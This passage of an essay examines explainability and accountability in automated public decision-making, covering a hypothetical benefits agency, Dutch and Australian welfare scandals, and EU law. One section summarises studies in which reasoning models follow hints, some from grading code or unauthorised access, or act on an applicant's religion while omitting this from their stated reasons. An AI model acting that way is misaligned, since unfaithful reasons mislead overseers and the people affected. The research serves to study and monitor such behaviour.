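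If 98% of flags are correct, a flag is a good reason to open a claimant's file. The director might argue that it is also a good reason for the decision itself, but the rules make payment depend on the claimant's own circumstances, not on what is usual among people with similar files. A claimant who was wrongly flagged can dispute a claim about their wages by producing a payslip, but has no comparable way to dispute a percentage.

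The other kinds of explanation are still useful. If the claimant moved only once, the second answer tells them which mistake to correct, whether or not they have a legal right to hear it. Anyone with access to the system can also test that answer by changing the input and running it again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applied this test to language models, which had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. So the second kind of explanation is becoming easier to get, even from systems that nobody can inspect like a points table.

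The third kind can also exist without the other two. A caseworker who opens the file and finds wages above the limit can explain the decision properly without knowing why the system flagged the file.

### Who needs the explanation

The usual argument for explainable AI is that people cannot be responsible for doing something they do not understand. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds an argument based on the people affected by an action, whom he calls the "patients" of responsibility. People who make decisions with AI are answerable to these patients, who may demand reasons. Coeckelbergh suggests that this may be the main justification for explainability.

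His argument changes what counts as a good explanation. A chart of a model's weights might satisfy the analyst who set the threshold but be useless to the claimant. The claimant is also owed reasons even if the decision was correct and the caseworker understood it perfectly. But his argument does not settle how much detail anyone may demand. An agency that publishes every detail of how it detects fraud may help people commit it, so a claimant has a weaker case for knowing the exact formula than for knowing which rule they broke.

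Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make a similar demand in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, starting from the person who acts. They argue that closing a responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for the particular decision. To meet the epistemic condition for responsibility, that person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. They conclude that having the system give reasons for its recommendations is often the most suitable way to ensure that someone can properly be held responsible.

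At the benefits agency, such a system might report that the claimant's wages in March exceeded the limit, and attach the payslip. That could shorten a 20-minute check to fit into 2.4 minutes. The caseworker would have a specific reason to confirm or reject, and could repeat it to the claimant. But a false, persuasive reason could be worse than a score alone, because a hurried caseworker may take it as a sign that somebody has already checked the case.

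### When a model writes out its reasons

Language models can produce a fluent reason for any decision within seconds. Many also write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. This text may not accurately explain why the model answered as it did, even if it appears to.

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its answer. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies this distinction to clinical predictions.

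In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models for faithfulness. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered each question once without help and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If it switched to that option, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought disclosed that it had relied on the hint. There were six kinds of hint:

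- a user's opinion about the answer
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a small square that marked the chosen option in a series of examples
- an answer hidden in the question's metadata
- a piece of grading code that contained the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the models used hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it disclosed them less than 2% of the time.

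Later tests have produced higher figures for some models. Young put 498 questions to 12 models with public weights, using similar but more explicit hints. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as unauthorised access (79.4%), and least often acknowledged hints that they had given the same answer before (35.5%).

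*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had written in several system cards that the test was uninformative because its newer models hardly used the hints any more. In the replication, all thirty models still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely mentioned doing so, although outsiders can see only a summary of their reasoning.

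Every model was also less likely to disclose a correct hint than an incorrect one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference may arise because a model that did not need the hint has no influence to disclose. Excluding questions that a model sometimes solved without help reduced the difference to 19 points, but every model still showed one. If the pattern holds outside exams, models will be least likely to disclose what influenced them when the result looks right, which is also when people are unlikely to check.

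These percentages are imprecise because they depend heavily on who or what judges the transcripts. Young's main judge, a language model, found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, but a different method found it in 82.6% of the same cases. The Redwood replication could not reproduce the original result for DeepSeek-R1 with its usual judge, but came close with an older one. The underlying difficulty, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is that nobody can observe faithfulness directly. The tests consistently show, however, that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

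The person affected by a decision may see even less than these tests suggest, because they usually receive the answer without the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases, the words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so leaving out the hint was not exactly a refusal to explain. But an agency that sends claimants only a model's final text cannot assume that the text includes everything relevant from the reasoning.

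### Influences that are harder to spot

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions like those of a bank or an employer. They gave the models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed the decision but that the models didn't list among their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive obstacle in one and judged that good credit outweighed them in the other.

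That effect is small, and the models date from 2025, but it is still a serious problem for a bank that explains its decisions by forwarding the model's reasons. Each applicant would receive a sensible letter about debt, and nothing in either letter would show that religion had made a difference.

Whether a model records an influence on its answer also depends on where the influence came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on contested topics, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of which side the user preferred. The models received this evidence either in the user's message or as the same text from a tool, as they would when reading someone's email. When the answer matched the user's preference, every model was less likely to have recorded a decision to tailor it if the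 evidence came from the tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

Gema and colleagues found that roughly half the answers matched the preference. Since each topic had two sides, some matches were probably coincidences, and in those cases there was no decision to record. But the finding should still concern the benefits agency if its agent reads caseworkers' notes and emails, because a colleague's remark that a claimant seems dishonest could affect the agent's decision without appearing in its reasoning.

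### What stated reasons are good for

Some evidence is positive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do next. One model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would judge a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

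The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also worked better than those from other models that had given the same answer, so the models seem to have some access to their own workings. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

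Anthropic similarly reported that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflected its later behaviour well. This helps an engineer predict what a model will do, or an auditor choose which cases to examine, but it is less useful to a claimant who has already lost the money and wants to know whether there was a good reason for the decision.

### The double-standard objection

People also misreport their reasons. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A model does much the same when it follows a hint and then gives a different reason for its answer.

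In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics often demand fuller explanations of algorithms' decisions than of people's. A judge explains a sentence by citing beliefs and goals, and nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues thought that an explanation at the same level should be enough for an algorithm. According to Lang and colleagues, Alex London has made the related point that doctors often rely on an overall impression they cannot fully explain, and prescribe drugs whose workings nobody understands.

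This is a good objection to anyone who insists on knowing exactly how a model produced its output. It does not show that a model's stated reasons can replace a person's, because people do more than report on themselves when they give reasons. A caseworker who tells a claimant that their wages were above the limit commits to that as the justification for the decision. If the claimant produces a payslip showing lower wages, the caseworker has to restore the payments or find another reason. The caseworker also has to apply the same rule to the next claimant. Others can hold the caseworker to all this even if a bad mood first prompted the decision.

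A model's statement does not commit anyone in this way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A model can also write that it was wrong without changing how it handles the next file. But if a person at the agency checks the model's reason and adopts it, the claimant has somebody to argue with. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the reason reflects how the model reached its answer, as long as the reason is true and sufficient under the rules.

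Faithfulness also matters when checking whether the agency treats people alike. A bank employee who refused one applicant because of their debts, and approved another with the same debts, would owe both of them a better explanation. But the employee may never see the two files together, and each reason looks fine by itself. Comparing decisions across many cases, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, can reveal the inconsistency. People have hidden biases too, so their decisions need the same check as a machine's.

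### Whether explainable AI is enough, or even needed

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps. They use "explainability" to mean that a user can see and study how a system turns inputs into outputs.

Explainability is not sufficient. The points system is explainable in this sense, but it still gives the claimant no reason for losing the money. Explanations may also come too late or reach too few people. If experts need months to work out why a complicated system failed, their findings do not show that anybody could have predicted the failure, or that the person using the system knew it was their job to prevent it.

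Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a system need not be explainable for someone to be accountable or culpable. In their example, a military commander knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission, and it unlawfully kills civilians. A commander with enough training and knowledge of the system's limits can be accountable and culpable for that choice, even if nobody can explain what the system did. They say the same of a car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They consider the argument more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions.

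This argument is convincing about blame, because the commander knew that the system was unpredictable and can't use that as an excuse. It would fail for a commander whose superiors had wrongly said that the system was reliable, and the superiors would then have to answer for that assurance.

It is less obvious that the commander can be fully accountable. Like the radiologist, the commander must explain why they used the system and why it attacked this particular house. If the wind had blown a shell off course, that cause would be enough to explain where it landed, but an attack on a chosen target needs a justification, such as the presence of enemy fighters. A commander who cannot give one has to admit to letting a machine attack people without knowing whether there was a reason to. This admission is damning, but it is a complete account of what the commander did. The commander can therefore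 still be accountable, although the relatives do not learn why the system chose that house.

An agency that stopped payments based on a score would have to make a similar admission. It could avoid this, even without a more explainable model, by having someone establish whether the claimant is entitled to the money before stopping payments. A diagnosis is a prediction about a fact, so a doctor can sometimes reasonably rely on a system's record alone, as with a drug that works for unknown reasons. An explanation from the system matters most when its record is not a good enough reason and nobody can check the particular case in time. The radiologist could have checked with a biopsy, which would have shown whether the tumour was malignant without anyone having to understand the network. But a biopsy has costs and risks, and recommending one after every disagreement might do more harm than good.

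## Public officials, automated decisions and the duty to explain

The claimant who lost their benefits can ask the agency for reasons. Parliament, courts, auditors and journalists can also ask why it decides cases the way it does, because it spends public money and uses the power of the state. Public accountability is the duty to answer them. The agency can fail in this duty even if every caseworker is willing to explain their own part.

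### What it takes to hold an official to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the official or organisation that has to explain its conduct to the forum. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court.

Automation can interfere with each part of this relationship:

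| Part | At the benefits agency | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The minister answers for the agency | The supplier and the analyst made the important choices, and parliament has never heard of them |
| Forum | Parliament, courts and auditors can investigate | Each court sees one claimant's file, while the fault shows only across thousands |
| Duty to explain | The agency must justify its decisions | The caseworker knows only the score, and the supplier owes the public no explanation |
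| Questions | The forum can ask for more detail | Nobody at the agency knows the answer |
| Judgment | The forum decides whether the agency acted properly | Nobody kept a record of which version of the model flagged the file |
| Consequences | A court can restore payments, and a minister can lose their job | The court corrects one file and the model keeps running |

Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what an agency publishes. An agency could put its model's error rate on its website every month and never have to defend it. Accountability, for him, also requires the possibility of consequences, which may be informal, such as bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure but usually depends on parliament to take an interest and put pressure on the minister.

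### Where the discretion goes

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case. Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had a lot of it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how these officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave one young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could afford to pay for university. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials who deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that their decisions in effect become the policy.

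The grants department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, and the caseworker at the benefits agency works in one. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. An official assessed an application only if the student objected. In the last stage, a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, and the staff maintain the software, answer questions and handle objections.

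Someone still has to interpret vague terms in the law, but the software's designers now do it once, for everyone. The designers of the student finance system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. An official who misread the same rules would have affected only the students whose files they handled.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Data analysts have also gained discretion, because they look for patterns that determine which cases should be checked. The remaining officials see only the files the system sends them.

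Decisions also pass from one agency to another. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, its computer notifies the agency that pays child benefit. That agency's decision then prompts another agency to prepare a means-tested supplement. A mistake in the birth record can affect both later decisions. Zouridis and colleagues found that some systems cannot delete a decision that an agency has withdrawn, so staff can only add a note that it was wrong.

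Formally, a minister or senior manager must still approve each new application or link between systems, so parliament always has someone to question. But these officials can approve a system without knowing what its designers decided, and members of parliament can hardly ask about a choice that nobody has mentioned.

The effect of automation on the officials who remain is less clear. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) studied 549 Dutch inspectors. Automation made them feel they had less discretion. It also made their enforcement both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain this change.

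### Three kinds of black box

People often call a system a black box when they cannot find out why it produced a result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt Guido Noto La Diega's distinction between technical, organisational and legal black boxes, which stop a forum from getting an answer in different ways:

- In a technical black box, nobody can follow how the system turned the data into a result.
- In an organisational black box, people understand parts of the process, but they work in different departments, agencies and companies, and no forum questions them together.
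- In a legal black box, somebody could explain the system, but trade secrecy or a contract allows them to refuse.

Software can be a technical black box without machine learning. The Dutch tax and child benefit systems applied ordinary calculations, yet Zouridis and colleagues found their decision rules "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts. Staff had added to old programs for years, and nobody could separate the rules from the rest of the software.

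Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which private contractors for American welfare systems could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an allowance for childcare. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than was reasonable. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs might have to return the whole year's allowance, even if the unproven amount was small. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

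From 2013, the administration used a risk model to select applications for officials to check. The model learned from earlier cases, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the administration €2.75 million.

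These officials were in much the same position as the caseworker at the benefits agency, but the model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. People wrote and enforced the rule that a family could lose its entire childcare benefit over a small shortfall, and making the model perfectly explainable would not have changed that rule.

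Several institutions had a chance to stop the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation of the benefits law until October 2019. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and officials, but also the courts and parliament, which had passed the law. It also criticised the ministry for giving parliament poor information.

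The government resigned on 15 January 2021. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and returned to office. The political consequences came years after the harm and did not last long for some of those involved.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used much simpler software. It compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

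Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while unemployed. Their annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, so the averaging treats them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They appear to owe money, and they must prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

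Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually checked the discrepancy first. Without those checks, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention this. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

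That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The forum had asked the right question and reached the right judgment, but the judgment had consequences only for the claimants in those cases. The scheme continued for everyone else until late 2019.

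In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. A year later the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

Robodebt strongly supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim that gaps can arise without learning systems, at least for public accountability. The software did only simple arithmetic, and critics had identified the flaw in averaging within months of the wider rollout. Robodebt is weaker evidence for a gap in culpability. People had received legal advice and could have acted on it, so the commission easily found individuals to criticise.

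The Dutch case is more mixed because its model did learn, and an official who does not know why a file scored highly will find it harder to give the parent a reason. But in both scandals, automation mainly allowed the state to repeat the same mistake many times before anyone with the power to stop it had to answer for it, and neither scandal depended on software that nobody could predict.

### A football match that never took place

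A more recent British case involved a language model. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

Parliament's Home Affairs Committee asked where the claim had come from. The chief constable first said that the force did not use AI and attributed the mistake to an internet search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this. The invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary said that she no longer had confidence in him. She could not dismiss him, because that power belonged to an elected local commissioner, but he retired within days.

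The chief inspector of constabulary found that the force had also looked for evidence to support the ban and had overstated the threat from the visiting fans, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot's invented match caused either the ban or the resignation. Accountability did work, because a forum kept asking questions, the first answer turned out to be false, and somebody faced consequences.

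The error was easier to discover because anyone could check whether the match had happened. If the model had instead made the fans sound slightly more dangerous, the committee would have had nothing so easy to ask about, and the chief constable might never have learned that his answer was wrong.

### What a claimant can demand under EU law

If the benefits agency is in the European Union, the claimant can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. If a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects, as defined in Article 22, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

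The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled a long dispute over what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good.

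The court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

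A company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision merely by claiming a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), it must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This allows some outside scrutiny, though the claimant may never see the information.

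The right can also take years to enforce. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, even though Dun & Bradstreet had provided nothing further. She challenged that refusal, and the case reached the EU's court. More than five years after the first ruling, the EU's court told the Austrian court hearing her challenge how to interpret the law and sent the case back.

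The agency can also argue that its decisions about the benefits claimant are not solely automated, because a caseworker confirms every flag. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court interpreted that term broadly. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The claimant could argue that a caseworker with 2.4 minutes per file draws strongly on the flag in the same way. Better evidence that the caseworker really decides would weaken the claimant's right to an explanation under Article 15, but it would also make it more reasonable to expect the caseworker to give one.

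Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this problem. It covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person is involved, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for organisations that use AI. It applies to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who may receive or keep essential benefits. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

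It is less clear when Article 86 took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list that chapter among the exceptions, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so an agency could plausibly argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

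Older systems have even longer to comply. If the agency's model was in use before the new date, the Act covers it only after its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A claimant who loses payments today may therefore have to rely on other laws.

| What the claimant wants | What EU law offers |
|---|---|
| The data the agency holds about them | Available under the GDPR, whoever made the decision |
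| An explanation of how the model reached its result | Available under the GDPR if the decision counts as solely automated |
| An explanation of the model's role in a decision that a caseworker confirmed | Promised by Article 86, but possibly not enforceable against an existing system until 2030 |
| The full formula or program | No general right, and a court may keep trade secrets from the claimant |
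| A reason under the benefit rules for stopping the money | Article 86 comes closest, but national administrative law is usually the better route |

The last row matters most to the claimant. Many countries have long required public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whatever technology they use. Dutch law, for example, requires decisions to rest on sound reasons. A claimant who shows that the agency's only reason was a score may be able to get the decision annulled without learning anything about the model.

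The AI Act would not cover a scheme like Robodebt either. Its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule. The GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

### Whether officials need reasons of their own

These laws are based on the idea that people should be able to learn the reasons for a public decision. Some philosophers go further and argue that a government loses part of its right to rule when it cannot give those reasons.

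In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He argues that a process for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms that people cannot follow make both harder, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even if they produce better results. He compares this to rule by experts. Experts may well know more, but citizens can reasonably object to obeying decisions when they cannot judge the basis for them.

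Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from the interests of the individual. She argues that people need to know the rules an institution applies to them so that they can plan around those rules, spot mistakes and argue their case, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that the powerful owe explanations to the political community as a whole, because its members must be able to tell whether the powerful are entitled to use their power and are using it properly.

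Robodebt shows why the difference between Vredenburgh's demand and Lazar's matters. The claimants who won before Carney's tribunal had learned enough to argue their cases, so Vredenburgh's demand was at least partly met. But the public did not learn that a tribunal had found the whole method defective, so Lazar's demand was not met.

These arguments should not require officials to agree personally with their decisions. A tax clerk may think the rate set by parliament is too high, but can still state the rule and point to the facts that bring a taxpayer under it, and parliament can explain why the rule exists. A caseworker who has only a score cannot point to any such facts.

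A defender of automation can accept all this and reply that written rules are easier to scrutinise than human discretion. Nobody could have inspected the thinking of the official who saw a student arrive by car, and an unfair pattern might be very hard to prove when thousands of officials each use their own judgment. A program does not see the car, and it treats the next student in the same way. Bovens and Zouridis propose that agencies publish their decision trees, electronic forms and checklists, so that citizens can check their own cases and challenge the choices built into the system.

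They also cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that legal quality rose strongly when an expert system fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred when the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. On this evidence, having an official confirm a computer's incomplete advice, much as the benefits agency has chosen to do, may work worse than either full automation or an official working alone.

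The reply works well for fixed rules that an agency publishes. It is less convincing for the old Dutch systems, whose rules even experts could not extract. It does not apply directly to a model that has learned patterns from past cases, because nobody wrote those patterns down as rules.

Rules can also be too rigid. When Dutch prosecutors handled speeding cases individually, they could reduce a fine if the driver convinced them that a traffic sign had been missing. The automated system that replaced them did not allow this. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when its result would be plainly unjust. The law behind the childcare scandal had no such clause until 2020.

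A minister can explain the choice of threshold for flagging people even if nobody fully understands the model. An analyst currently sets that threshold, but the choice is political. If it were raised, the model would probably wrongly flag fewer people but miss more overpayments, and parliament can debate that trade-off without knowing anything about neural networks.

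## Active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm before it happens

Before parliament can debate the threshold for flagging claimants, somebody at the benefits agency has to notice that setting it is a political choice and say so. If no claimant has lost money yet, there is nobody to blame and nothing to explain, but somebody may already be failing in their active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm.

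Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed a gap in active responsibility. They build on older work about officials and engineers.

### Bovens's two questions

In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), a book about wrongdoing in large organisations, Mark Bovens distinguishes passive responsibility, which concerns the question "Why did you do it?", from active responsibility, which concerns the question "What is to be done?" He treats active responsibility as a virtue. People who have it notice when something threatens to violate a norm, think about the consequences, judge for themselves, follow a consistent code that others can check, and take the duties of their role seriously.

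A caseworker who confirms 200 flags a day, as instructed, takes the duties of the role seriously in one sense. But if most of the flagged claimants are seasonal workers and the caseworker never wonders why, the caseworker lacks the first item on Bovens's list, an adequate perception of threatened violations of norms.

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, later made a similar distinction within accountability. The word can mean a relationship between an official and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament, or a virtue of the official, close to a sense of responsibility. Anyone can check whether the parliament has the power to question the minister, but people disagree about what the virtue requires.

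The political scientists Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich had one such disagreement in the 1930s and 1940s. Finer thought a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day. Friedrich thought officials should respond to commonly felt needs instead of submitting to an arbitrary will. Finer would probably say that a caseworker who slows the queue down to check files is defying a lawful instruction, which nobody elected them to do.

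It is reasonable to worry about officials who put their own politics above the law. That worry applies less to a caseworker who checks whether someone is entitled to benefits, because the caseworker is carrying out parliament's decision about who is entitled. The officials who gave Australian ministers the Robodebt savings they wanted were obedient, but they helped run an unlawful scheme.

### Engineers without a settled role

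The Dutch scholar Udo Pesch argued in 2015 that engineers find active responsibility especially hard because society has never settled what their role is. Science, business and government each have familiar goals and ways of holding people to account, such as peer review, competition and elections (Pesch 2020, *Responsibility in a complex world*). Engineers work across all three areas and, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise the problem, may not know whether they are scientists, technicians or businesspeople, or whether to aim for truth, innovation or market share.

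Pesch's explanation is historical. Philosophers and statesmen have thought about the state, the market and science since these institutions began, but nobody gave technology the same attention, and its place among them came about largely by accident.

The 1986 Challenger disaster shows the conflict between roles. The night before the space shuttle's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected. A senior Thiokol manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his recommendation. The shuttle launched the next day, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

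Evidence about engineers in general is thinner. ASEE Prism's *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021) describes an American research project on whether engineers recognise a duty to protect the public, know how to intervene and are willing to act. According to the researchers, past work suggests engineers may distance themselves from this duty, but few studies have tested this. In one that did, the sociologist Erin Cech (2014) followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges and found that their concern for public welfare declined during their studies.

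Pesch's account fits some engineers better than others. Engineers who design bridges often need a licence, which they can lose for endangering the public, but most software engineers don't need one. Software engineers' professional bodies have written codes of ethics, but a code may have little effect by itself. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas. The participants they asked to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code made much the same choices as the others.

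### Gaps of obligation and gaps of virtue

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways people can fail in their active responsibility, using a classification by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand. One is a gap of obligation, in which people don't see a duty as theirs. The example is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes she benefits the public by making life more comfortable. Because of her education or the culture of her industry, she also believes it is not her job to limit the effects of her products on people's well-being, privacy or political freedom.

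In a gap of virtue, people know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A soldier may know that international law restricts the use of a new AI weapon system, but still use it illegally because of poor training or because they have not yet learned to resist pressure from superiors.

"Virtue" is an odd word for some of this because it suggests a flaw in the soldier's character, when the army may have failed to provide the training. The term also covers both people who cannot act and people who will not, though they need different remedies. More training helps a soldier who doesn't understand the weapon but does little for one who is afraid to disobey.

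Both kinds of gap could affect everyone involved in the benefits agency's model:

| Party | Gap of obligation | Gap of virtue |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its managers think they owe the agency a good score on their own test data, and nothing more | They want to test the model on this agency's claimants, but the contract gives them no access to the files |
| Director | Thinks that the supplier's tests settle whether the model is suitable | Doubts the tests, but has promised savings by the end of the year |
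| Analyst | Thinks of the threshold as a technical setting | Realises that it decides who loses money, but is afraid to question the savings target |
| Caseworker | Thinks that the job is to clear the queue | Wants to check the files, but has 2.4 minutes for each and little practice |
| Minister | Thinks that the details are a matter for experts | Wants to supervise the scheme, but cannot tell a good test from a bad one |

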